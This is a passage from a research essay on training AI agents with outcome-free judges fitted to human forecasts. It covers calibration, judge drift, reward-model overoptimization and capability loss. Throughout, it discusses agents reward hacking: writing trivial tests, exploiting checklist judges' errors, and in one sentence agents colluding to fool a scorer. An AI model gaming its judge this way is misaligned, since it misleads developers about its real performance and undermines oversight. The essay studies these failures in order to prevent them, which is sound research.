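Training on human forecasts alone did not measurably worsen calibration, since the differences among the second, third and fourth rows are smaller than the variation between runs. With Llama-3.3-70B as the first forecaster, the model trained on human forecasts had a somewhat higher calibration error than the one trained on outcomes (0.063 against 0.049), but the runs varied by about that much.

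The crowd forecast the training questions much better than the language models did, with a Brier score of 0.085 against the models' average of 0.196. Some of that skill probably came from late information. Dai and colleagues built the human forecasts for Polymarket questions from market prices between a question's opening and its close, and by the end of that period a price may already reflect most of the answer. These labels aren't strictly outcome-free, and few overseers of an AI agent will forecast as well as a market whose traders can follow the event as it unfolds.

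The corrupted versions are more informative about an ordinary overseer. Adding 0.1 to every human forecast tripled the calibration error and barely changed the AUC, as expected if the model inherits a constant bias. This happened even though the small model was also learning from the true results. The random numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they pulled the average towards 0.5 instead of averaging out. An overseer's careless guesses would pull a foresight model's predictions the same way if they cluster around the middle of the scale. Subtracting 0.1 did no harm, but only because 83% of the test questions resolved to "No".

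Training a forecaster directly on results also improves calibration, at least on similar questions. Dai and colleagues tested the model from *Future-as-Label*, which was trained on 5,120 resolved questions, and found a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.111 before training. On questions from a different market, Kalshi, training raised the error from 0.097 to 0.159. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several scoring formulas as training rewards for forecasters. All of them reduced both the Brier score and the calibration error, but the formula that gave the best calibration did not give the best ranking.

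Prompting a strong model without further training produces good ranking more easily than good calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged whether evidence supported scientific hypotheses. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were no better than always predicting the base rate. Rescaling the scores against known results corrected most of the calibration error but could not improve the ranking. Models trained on results improved in both, but only their calibration carried over to new scientific fields. This study and the Kalshi test therefore suggest different answers about whether calibration transfers.

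### Judges of unfinished work

An agent's judge has to forecast from a partly finished task, and there is little evidence on how well judges do this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.1's Brier score of 0.129 splits into reliability of 0.006, resolution of 0.040 and uncertainty of 0.163. It was well calibrated, and its estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results. The study also shows that a calibration check needs many outcomes. With 1,507 tasks per estimate, the researchers could detect errors of 2 to 4.5 percentage points, but on two benchmarks with 40 tasks per estimate, an error of about 4 points could have been chance.

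These estimates were for groups of tasks, so they reveal little about the value of one step. Most studies of individual episodes show the judge the finished work. In *InSTA* (2025), a language model's verdicts on whether web agents had succeeded agreed with human labels 93.1% of the time. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges read records of 292 web-agent runs, including the final page, and 32% of the runs had succeeded. When the general-purpose language models judged a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the real successes. All the judges were poor at noticing side effects, which a developer would especially want to know about. Both studies count verdicts above a cut-off, so neither shows whether the underlying probabilities were accurate. A judge that hasn't seen the end of the task presumably does worse.

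*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a suitable definition for unfinished work. At step $t$, the agent's stated confidence $c_t$ should match the probability of eventual success given the history so far:

$$c_t \approx P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$$

The target is eventual success because a long task usually has many valid next steps, so the correctness of a single step is poorly defined. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a coarser definition, with one confidence for the whole episode. The first paper's important warning for a foresight model is that a score computed over all steps together mixes foresight with task difficulty and step depth.

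Suppose an agent gets equal numbers of easy tasks, which it completes 90% of the time, and hard tasks, which it completes 10% of the time. A judge that gives every action 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.90, higher than that of any language model discussed above. But it gives the same score to every action available in a given situation, so an agent trained myopically on its approval would learn nothing.

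### The errors that matter for a reward

A one-step update compares actions within one situation. Write $q(a)$ for the real usefulness of action $a$ and $b(a)$ for the judge's bias on it. If $a$ is really better than $a'$, the judge still prefers $a'$ when

$$b(a') - b(a) > q(a) - q(a')$$

A constant bias cancels when the agent compares two actions, but a bias that favours one kind of action doesn't. Small differences in bias only reverse the ranking of actions that are nearly equal, so the agent loses little by choosing the wrong one. The agent makes serious mistakes only when the overseer badly overrates one kind of action, as the psychiatrists did with suspicious patients. The overall calibration error can miss this because it averages over all actions. Calibration matters in its own right mainly when the developer adds approval to an immediate reward.

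None of these studies measures this for a foresight model. Researchers could repeat Goldberg's comparison with an agent's steps in place of patients. They would pick situations from the test-writing task, take two possible test suites in each, have a frozen copy of the agent continue many times from both, and score the resulting programs on hidden tests. This would measure how useful each suite really is, and neither the overseer nor the foresight model would see the results. By the same arithmetic as before, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two suites with success rates near 0.6 takes about 192 continuations of each, or 76,800 for 200 situations. That is feasible for short programs but probably not for tasks that take an agent a day.

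The researchers would then count how often the overseer, a foresight model fitted to the overseer's forecasts, and a judge fitted to audited outcomes from other situations each rank the better suite higher. They would train the judge on increasing numbers of outcomes to find how many it needs to outperform the foresight model. That number would give a rough measure of the overseer's bias on the comparisons used in training.

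## Whether the judge drifts when nothing corrects it

A foresight model that starts out well calibrated can still get worse as training goes on. The judge drifts when its scores move further over time from either the overseer's considered judgement or the facts, depending on which is the standard. If the judge has moved away from the overseer, new forecasts from the overseer can correct it. If the overseer is wrong too, new forecasts will repeat the error, and only outcomes or a better-informed overseer can correct it.

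Drift has four main causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Would fresh forecasts fix it? | Would outcome data fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | A judge fitted to forecasts about short scripts starts scoring work on large databases | Yes, if the overseer understands databases | Yes, if the outcomes come from database work |
| Training pressure | The agent learns that the judge overrates plans with numbered steps | Yes, unless the overseer overrates them too | Audited outcomes would; measured rewards could bring in hacks |
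| Self-training | Each new judge learns from the last one's scores and copies its errors | Yes | Yes, but forecasts are enough to stay close to the overseer |
| A changing world | A software library that the overseer used to recommend stops working | Only if the overseer has heard about it | Yes, if the outcomes are recent |

### Situations the overseer never judged

In an unfamiliar situation, a judge applies the pattern that fitted its old labels, which can lead it to the opposite of the right answer. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of the signs in adults. A model fitted to the judgements of nurses on adult wards could therefore count those signs as evidence against infection in a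 newborn.

The judge needs labels from the new situations, so old outcomes wouldn't help here any more than old forecasts would. New forecasts are available sooner than new outcomes, since an overseer who understands databases can judge the first step of a database project long before anyone knows how the project turned out.

### Training pressure

Even if the tasks stay the same, training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this at OpenAI. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against those models, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

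They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the score is back to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far. A developer who trains that far gets a model no better than the untrained one, although the smaller reward model's score has kept rising.

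Gao and colleagues give two explanations for the shape of this curve. The first is noise. If the judge's score is the true value plus random error, and both vary equally, each extra point of score adds only half a point of true value on average. This makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make the true value fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the model giving answers outside the range the judge learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

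The gold model stands in for the overseer in this experiment, so the curve shows drift away from the overseer's judgement. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the raters' labels and what people really want. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, but this offers little reassurance now that agents have worked together to fool a scorer.

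Fresh labels should postpone the fall. Suppose developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and fit a new judge before each one. Adding up the gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the benefit is $\beta d \log k$. Going from one judge to four adds about $1.39\,\beta d$, and it takes sixteen judges to add that much again. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same for every new judge, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

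Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a fixed set of labels can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The distance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted well, although for the smallest reward models it did no better than a plain logarithm. The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. It leaves open what happens when they choose new comparisons as the model changes, which is how a developer would try to correct drift.

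Recent work finds the same rise and fall with language models that mark answers against a checklist. *Rubric Dropout* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on GPT-4o-mini's marks, while a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked its answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, Claude's score for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The test questions came from different collections than the training questions, which probably accounts for some of the decline.

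They tried ignoring a random part of each checklist at every step, so that the agent can't rely on any one item. Ignoring about half the items reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points, a modest improvement that required no new labels. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the checklist before training, on the grounds that remedies applied during training leave its defects in place. A developer could do something similar with a foresight model by searching for actions it overrates and asking the overseer about them before the agent finds them.

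Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the errors an agent exploited, 53,447 wrongly credited checklist items, into three groups. The judge had accepted part of a requirement as the whole in 36.0% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 34.6%, and matched the topic but not the exact claim in 29.4%. These shares barely changed during training, even as the weak judge made more errors. If the mix of a foresight model's errors were as stable, an overseer could find most of the types early and concentrate the new forecasts on them.

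Myopic optimization doesn't remove this pressure, because the judge's approval is often the only reward for an early step, so all the optimization on that step goes toward raising the judge's score.

### Judges that learn from earlier judges

Fresh forecasts cost money, so a developer may be tempted to let the current judge label data for the next one. Suppose each new judge overrates long plans by 0.02 more than its labels do. If each judge learns only from the one before it, the errors add up, and the tenth judge overrates long plans by 0.20. If a share $w$ of the labels in every round are fresh forecasts, the error $e$ follows

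$$e_{n+1} = (1-w)\,e_n + 0.02$$

and levels off at $0.02/w$. With a fifth of the labels fresh, the error never exceeds 0.10.

Results from published self-training experiments look better than this arithmetic, but they cover only a few rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model's agreement with known preferences between pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after one round of training on its own ratings. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) followed a judge of images and text for four rounds. The judge improved by about 10% on average in the first round and about 3% in each later one, but progress was slow or volatile on some kinds of task.

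In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), with a language model as the judge, one model's win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round and then fell to 16.9% in the third. The researchers call this a known problem and think that reusing the same prompts in every round may contribute. But they measured the model that was learning from the judge, so the drop doesn't prove that the judge got worse.

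*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) argues that training a judge on its own most confident labels will improve it if it is right more than half the time, and accuracy did rise over several rounds on three datasets. But a judge that ranks 80% of all pairs correctly may still prefer trivial tests to thorough ones almost every time, and training on its confident labels would then probably strengthen that preference.

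One safeguard against drift is to check the judge against outside labels in every round. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) has the judge write several assessments of each pair of answers and discards any whose verdict disagrees with the known label. It also starts each round from the original model, so errors in one judge's parameters don't pass directly to the next. For a foresight model, the overseer's forecasts could serve as the known labels, which would keep the judge close to the overseer without using realized outcomes.

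Scores can also drift without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model edited essays over several rounds using feedback from a judge. That judge gave the edited essays much higher scores than human raters did, while a judge that rated the same essays separately stayed close to the humans. The effect was more likely when the writer and the judge shared the same context. A foresight model that scores a long episode should therefore probably start with a fresh context at each step and read the history as a record rather than as a conversation it took part in.

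### A changing world and an overseer without feedback

Forecasts go out of date when the facts they rely on change. An overseer may have given high scores to plans that used a certain library, and the judge will keep scoring such plans highly after a new version of the library breaks them. Asking the overseer again helps only if they know about the new version. Recent outcomes would reveal the problem even to an overseer who doesn't.

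The agent can change too. If it used to fail at large rewrites and has since learned to do them, old forecasts that assumed it would carry on by itself are now too low. No one made a mistake, but the developer still needs new forecasts.

Whether an overseer can forecast well for years without seeing results is partly a psychological question. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree, but concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable regularities and enough opportunity to learn them, which includes quick, clear feedback.

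Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well. Experienced commanders usually consider only one plan, run through it mentally, and change it if it wouldn't work. This is close to what an overseer does when judging an agent's step, but the commanders had more than a decade of real and simulated fires to learn from. Chess is another good environment. Masters learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and every game ends with a clear result.

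Clinical predictions have often been much worse. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a patient would turn violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison. Kahneman and Klein consider the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events essentially unpredictable, so practice can't produce skill at predicting them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience teaches only when feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable.

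Feedback doesn't necessarily reduce confidence, either. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. A developer therefore can't use an overseer's confidence to detect drift.

This research is limited as evidence about drift because it concerns how people acquire skill, not how quickly they lose it once feedback stops. Klein's tradition also often identifies experts by their colleagues' opinions, a weaker standard than a chess rating. The most reasonable inference is that an overseer who learned a field through quick feedback can make useful forecasts there without seeing the agent's outcomes. This inference doesn't extend to a two-year research project, because the overseer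 may never have had the feedback needed to learn which early steps lead to good results.

### Noticing drift without outcomes

The simplest check is to regularly sample the agent's recent actions, collect new forecasts from raters who can't see the judge's scores, and compare the two. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an average gap of 0.05 at two standard errors takes $(2 \times 0.2/0.05)^2 = 64$ forecasts for each kind of action. The same check with yes-or-no outcomes and a 60% success rate would take 384 outcomes. The sample should include plenty of actions that the judge scored highly, since training pushes the agent toward them.

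Asking about a few fixed sets of actions can also help to identify the cause.

| Where the gap appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| On new tasks, even for a copy of the agent that never trained on the judge | Unfamiliar situations |
| On old tasks, only for the agent that trained on the judge, with the judge too high | Training pressure |
| On old records, between successive judges, while the overseer's answers stay the same | Self-training |
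| On old records, between the overseer's old and new answers | A changed world, or a change in the overseer |

An easier check is to fit several judges to the same forecasts with different random seeds and measure how far their scores differ. The judges will tend to disagree where they have little data, so disagreement is a reasonable sign of an unfamiliar situation. It is a poor way to detect the overseer's own mistakes, because every judge learned them. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

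Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the agent's behavior. They gave the agent the checklist, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the checklist. This difference shrinks as the agent learns what the checklist rewards. When the agent trained with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave the agent its best score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training. The method needs written criteria, so it would suit a prompted foresight model better than one fitted to numbers.

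Forecasts also have to agree with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten rules that probabilities must obey. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. They measure a violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. For an event with forecast $a$ and its opposite with forecast $b$, this is

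$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

which is zero when $a + b = 1$ and about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. They count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure.

Another rule is that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The table applies this rule to invented forecasts from two judges about an agent that has just written trivial tests.

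| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Real frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the program pass the agent's own tests? | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| If it passes them, will it really work? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Will it pass them and really work? | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Judge A fails the check because 0.90 × 0.80 is 0.72, not 0.50. Judge B passes because 0.95 × 0.80 is 0.76, but its answer to the last question is further from the truth. B's answers are consistent with each other, but they rest on the false assumption that programs that pass trivial tests usually work. An overseer with the same false belief would also pass the check.

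Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues tested a range of language models on questions with known answers, the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities but weak for other rules. But they compared different forecasters at one time, so the result doesn't show that a single judge becomes inconsistent as it drifts. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusting for but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A developer should therefore use consistency checks to look for problems but not train a model to pass them.

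The rules also need a judge that gives probabilities for several related questions. A network that gives each action a single score can't rank three actions in a circle, so checking for circles would reveal nothing.

### Following a judge through a long training run

No published study appears to have tracked an outcome-free judge's accuracy through long agent training. Farquhar and colleagues don't report whether their fixed judges' ratings became less accurate as the agents changed. Heath trained agents only briefly on his outcome-based judges, and notes that longer runs might restore performance on the task or bring back the hacking. The checklist experiments come closest to tracking a judge over time, but their judge scores whole answers, so there are no later steps to forecast.

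The test-writing task would be a good place to start, with several thousand training steps. Researchers would fit a judge to an overseer's forecasts, then train four groups of agents, each with its own copy of the judge. The first group's judge would stay fixed. The researchers would refit the second group's judge on fresh forecasts at regular intervals, the third's on its own scores, and the fourth's on audited outcomes for comparison.

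At each checkpoint, the researchers would repeat the paired comparison proposed for measuring calibration, using test suites that the current agent wrote. Disagreement between the judge and the overseer would measure the judge's drift from the overseer. Disagreement between the overseer and the hidden tests would measure the overseer's own error, which new forecasts can't remove. To study the effect of a changing world, the researchers could switch to a new version of a programming library halfway through and tell only half of the overseers.

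If the curves from 2022 apply, agents with the unchanging judge should write better programs for a while and then worse ones, and fresh forecasts should delay the decline. Collecting 64 forecasts on each of ten kinds of action at 20 checkpoints would be manageable. It comes to 12,800 forecasts per group, or about 430 hours of work at two minutes each.

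## What the agent loses in capability

A well-calibrated judge that never drifts can still limit an agent's performance, because the agent earns approval only for plans the overseer can recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat, and they say a MONA agent will "almost by definition" earn less reward than an ordinary one. They mean measured reward, and in the test-writing task a developer who used it to choose between the agents would have kept the wrong one.

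The real cost appears where the outcome measure is right and the plans the agent misses really are good.

### What perfect forecasts would achieve

Let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a policy $\pi$ until the task ends. If the approval for each action equals the return that $\pi$ would earn from the resulting state, then the immediate reward plus the approval equals $q_\pi(s,a)$. A fully trained myopic agent therefore picks the action with the highest $q_\pi$ in every state.

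If $\pi$ is the best possible policy, the agent becomes optimal too, because an optimal policy always takes the action with the highest value. This result, which Farquhar and colleagues call an "existence proof", shows that short-sighted training doesn't by itself limit what the agent can achieve, so any loss in capability has to come from the forecasts or from imperfect training.

If $\pi$ is only a good human expert, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert from every state, and it can do better, unlike an agent that copies the expert. The expert's own choice is always among the agent's options, so the option with the highest $q_\pi$ is at least as good. An agent that takes one step and then hands over to the expert therefore does no worse than the expert alone. The same argument applies to each later step, until the agent is doing the whole task.

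The improvement has limits, though. Suppose an expert at a board game wins 60% of games after opening A and 40% after opening B. Opening B is stronger, but the expert usually misses a reply that would win 80% of games. A myopic agent trained on the expert's values picks A and wins 60%. It would have found the reply after B, since that reply has a value of 0.8, but it never plays B.

To fix this, the overseer would have to forecast how well the agent, rather than the expert, would do after B. Asking about the agent therefore allows more capability, but only if the overseer knows that the agent has learned the reply. Playing many games from B would show whether it has, though the approval would then depend on outcomes.

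### How small errors add up

Both theorems assume exact values, and a real overseer has only estimates. Suppose that the judge's total score for an action, $\hat q(s,a)$, is always within $e$ of the expert's true value $q_\pi(s,a)$. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest score, while the expert would have picked $a_\pi$. Then

$$q_\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \hat q(s,a)-e\ \ge\ \hat q(s,a_\pi)-e\ \ge\ q_\pi(s,a_\pi)-2e$$

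The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the highest-scoring action. So a single choice by the agent is at most $2e$ worse than the expert's.

Now let $J_k$ be the expected return if the agent takes the first $k$ steps and the expert takes the rest. Moving from $J_k$ to $J_{k+1}$ replaces one of the expert's choices with one of the agent's, so it lowers the return by at most $2e$. Over $T$ steps,

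$$J_T - J_0 = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left(J_{k+1}-J_k\right) \ge -2eT$$

Here $J_0$ is the expert's return and $J_T$ is the agent's. With 20 steps and every forecast accurate to within 0.01, the agent's return can be up to 0.4 lower than the expert's. If finishing the task earns 1 and the expert succeeds 90% of the time, the agent might succeed only 50% of the time.

A loss close to this worst case is possible. Each of the 20 steps would have to offer a good action and one that lowers the chance of success by slightly less than 0.02. The judge would have to underrate the good action by 0.01 and overrate the other by 0.01 every time. Random errors would do much less damage, because they would often favour the good action. But training pushes an agent towards whatever the judge overrates, so random errors may become more damaging.

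An error shared by every action in a situation still causes no loss, so the limit depends on how much the errors differ within a situation. If a judge overrates every action by 0.30 to 0.32, the formula with $e = 0.32$ allows a loss of 12.8, which is absurd for a task with a reward of 1. Replacing $2e$ with the spread of 0.02 brings the limit back to 0.4.

Under the formula, larger steps can also reduce the possible loss. If the agent takes its 20 steps in groups of five and the judge scores each group, $T$ drops to 4 and the possible loss drops to 0.08, assuming the judge's errors are as small for groups as for single steps. Grouping still reduces the possible loss if the errors are larger for groups, as long as they are less than five times as large. But larger steps also leave more room for single-step hacks.

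### Noise in the camera task

As Farquhar and colleagues made the approval in the camera gridworld noisier, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon, partly because the noise was large relative to the differences in approval between moves. Each move reduces the reward by 0.01, so moving towards the goal and moving away from it usually differ by only about 0.02 in exact approval. One set of runs used noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, 45 times that difference, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would choose nearly at random. With a longer horizon, the reward of 1 for a box can count directly, and noise of 0.9 no longer hides it.

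With the approval removed completely, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. A likely reason is that noise sometimes gives a high score to a position where a box blocks the camera, while an approval of zero never does. A very poor judge can therefore be worse for safety than no judge, so before adding one, a developer should check that it ranks actions within a situation better than chance.

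These results cover only random errors. The sweep didn't include an overseer who consistently overrates the same kind of action, whose errors are harder to overcome. The agent also planned with complete knowledge of the board's rules, so the runs don't show how noise affects an agent that has to learn from samples.

The tasks with language models depended even less on good forecasts. The loan agent did well even though nothing rewarded it for putting useful information in its summaries. Lindner told Filan that an application contains perhaps five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. The agent improved mainly in the second step, where it got an immediate reward for a correct decision. A frozen model that made decisions from the MONA agent's summaries got only about half as much reward as the agent did. A task with hard early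 steps would be a much better test of whether approval can teach useful preparation.

### Heath's learned judge

In Heath's short runs in the same gridworld, the best agent with a learned judge did the intended task in 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for an agent with exact approval. That judge learned from labels that recorded how episodes turned out, which an outcome-free judge would lack, so the gap doesn't measure what an agent loses when a developer withholds outcomes.

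The judge's simple classifiers may have been unable to represent which moves lead to a good position, or the training may have been too short. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the one with exact approval trained for about a million. If a step is one move on the board, 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length episodes. The best agent's average return on the real task was −0.363. An agent that wandered for all 50 moves without scoring would get −0.50, so most episodes probably reached the move limit.

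A control run could help separate these explanations. If an agent with exact approval also did the task only about 12% of the time after 1,536 steps, the short budget would explain the result. If it did much better, the judge would be the problem.

### Judging steps and judging answers in mathematics

Mathematics offers more evidence about labels, because researchers can compare judgements of each step with a check of the final answer. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, made the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural-language task, using the school-level word problems in GSM8K. Training on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as training on the steps and needed less labelling, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps.

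Researchers who measured only final answers would have concluded that step labels were a waste of money. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and it is still marked correct when only the answer is checked.

In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that rewarding each correct step also produced better results than rewarding the final answer. They worked on harder problems, where a wrong answer gives little information about which step went wrong. The labelling was expensive because people marked 800,000 steps.

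The same kind of judge can improve accuracy on some problems and reduce it on others. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan et al. (2023) used judges that score each step to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose on GSM8K but unexpectedly fell on MATH, which has harder problems. They also found that how the step scores were combined into one reward mattered a great deal.

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, ten steps that each score 0.9 earn 9 and five earn 4.5, so a model can gain by padding its solution. If the reward is the product, the ten steps earn 0.35 and the five earn 0.59, which favours short solutions. Myopic training credits each step only with its own score, so the developer doesn't have to combine the scores, and padding brings no extra credit to the earlier steps.

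*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Alibaba, 2025) compares three sources of labels for training models to judge each step of a solution. The labels came from people, a language model, or rollouts, which continue a solution from a given step many times and count the correct answers. Rollout labels generally produced worse judges than the other two. A rollout can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one, so its result is only a rough guide to whether the step was correct. In this case, a judge trained on judgements alone wouldn't have lost any capability by going without outcomes.

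The researchers also combined the sources by keeping a label only if the language model and the rollouts agreed. This filter can change which action the judge prefers, even though it seems like a cautious way to use outcomes. Suppose that for each action the overseer votes "good" or "bad", a single rollout succeeds or fails independently of the vote, and the developer keeps only the matching pairs. The table uses the earlier invented numbers for the programming task.

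| Tests | Overseer votes "good" | Rollout succeeds | Labels kept | "Good" among kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 65% | 70% | 56% | 81% |
| Trivial, scored on the agent's own tests | 35% | 95% | 37% | 91% |
| Trivial, scored on hidden tests | 35% | 30% | 56% | 19% |

The overseer preferred thorough tests, but if the agent's own tests decided the outcome, a judge trained on the filtered labels would rate trivial ones higher. The filter multiplies the overseer's odds by the rollout's odds. For trivial tests, the odds of "good" are 0.35/0.65 from the overseer and 0.95/0.05 from the rollout, which multiply to about 10 to 1. When the overseer's votes are split, the rollouts largely determine the label. If the overseer voted "bad" every time, the filter would discard 95% of those labels but never turn one into "good".

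With hidden tests, the filter strengthens the overseer's preference. It is reasonable for mathematics, where an agent can't easily fake the answer key, but risky where the agent can influence the outcome. Either way, the resulting judge is no longer outcome-free.

These experiments also differ from a foresight model because a mathematics judge usually decides whether a step is correct, and a correct step may still be useless. The closest comparison for agents, Zhang's on household tasks, was too small to show whether outcome information helped.

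### Move 37 and an amateur's eye

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for AlphaGo to learn move 37, its surprising move against Lee Sedol. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less damaging to MONA than they suggest. He had watched the video of the match, in which Lee returned to the table after the move and thought hard about it instead of treating it as a blunder. The commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it once they had seen it.

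Filan thinks AlphaGo's real novelty was in its openings. Some moves that people considered bad turned out to be good, and a human might need to look ten moves ahead to see why. He pointed out that ten moves is still short compared with a typical game of about 200, so an overseer who can explore a few continuations might approve of many of these moves.

Filan proposed training a program like AlphaGo using the value function of a 5-dan amateur as the approval, then measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur, who would be strong but much weaker than a professional. Lindner liked the idea but doubted that the amateur's value function would have rated move 37 highly. Filan agreed, but thought a top professional's might have. Lindner suggested a team of experts who debate the move, and Filan suggested a cheaper option, an existing Go program of amateur strength that could look a few moves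 ahead.

Go suits this experiment because it has no reward hacks, so any difference in strength would be a real loss of capability. The amateur-strength program would probably have learned its value estimates from the results of earlier games, so it wouldn't be strictly outcome-free. That doesn't matter much when the results can't be hacked and the aim is only to find out how far an agent can surpass its judge.

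Theory can't establish in advance how much capability the agent loses. In a game of 200 moves the agent makes about 100 decisions, so forecasts accurate to within 0.01 allow a loss of up to 2, which is more than the whole range of winning probabilities. The limit is informative only if the errors are below 0.005. The theorem about experts doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that the agent would be at least as good as the amateur if the values were exact.

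When Filan asked whether DeepMind would spend $500 million on retraining AlphaGo this way, Lindner said it probably wasn't the right thing to do at that point. Both thought a graduate student could run a version with open-source programs, although it would need a lot of computing power.

### Recognising ideas and having them

Lindner is optimistic because he thinks people can evaluate ideas much better than they can come up with them. For example, he said he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it's a great idea that he would never have had himself. If he can give that kind of feedback to an agent, the agent could become a better researcher than he is, and researchers better than him could give the feedback.

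A small calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and an agent produces many ideas and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The table shows how many standard deviations above average that idea is likely to be, depending on how well the judge's scores correlate with real quality.

| Ideas compared | Perfect judge | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.3 |
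|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

If the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the ideas' actual quality, the idea it chooses from a hundred is better than about 96% of the agent's ideas, and the judge didn't have to think of any of them. With a correlation of 0.3, about what the clinical psychologists achieved in Goldberg's study, even a thousand ideas bring a smaller gain than ten ideas with a perfect judge. When the judge is weak, its quality therefore matters more than the number of ideas.

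The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to how the agent produced the idea. This is reasonable for the first batch of ideas but less so as the agent trains on the scores and learns what the judge rates highly. The calculation also assumes that the agent can produce good ideas.

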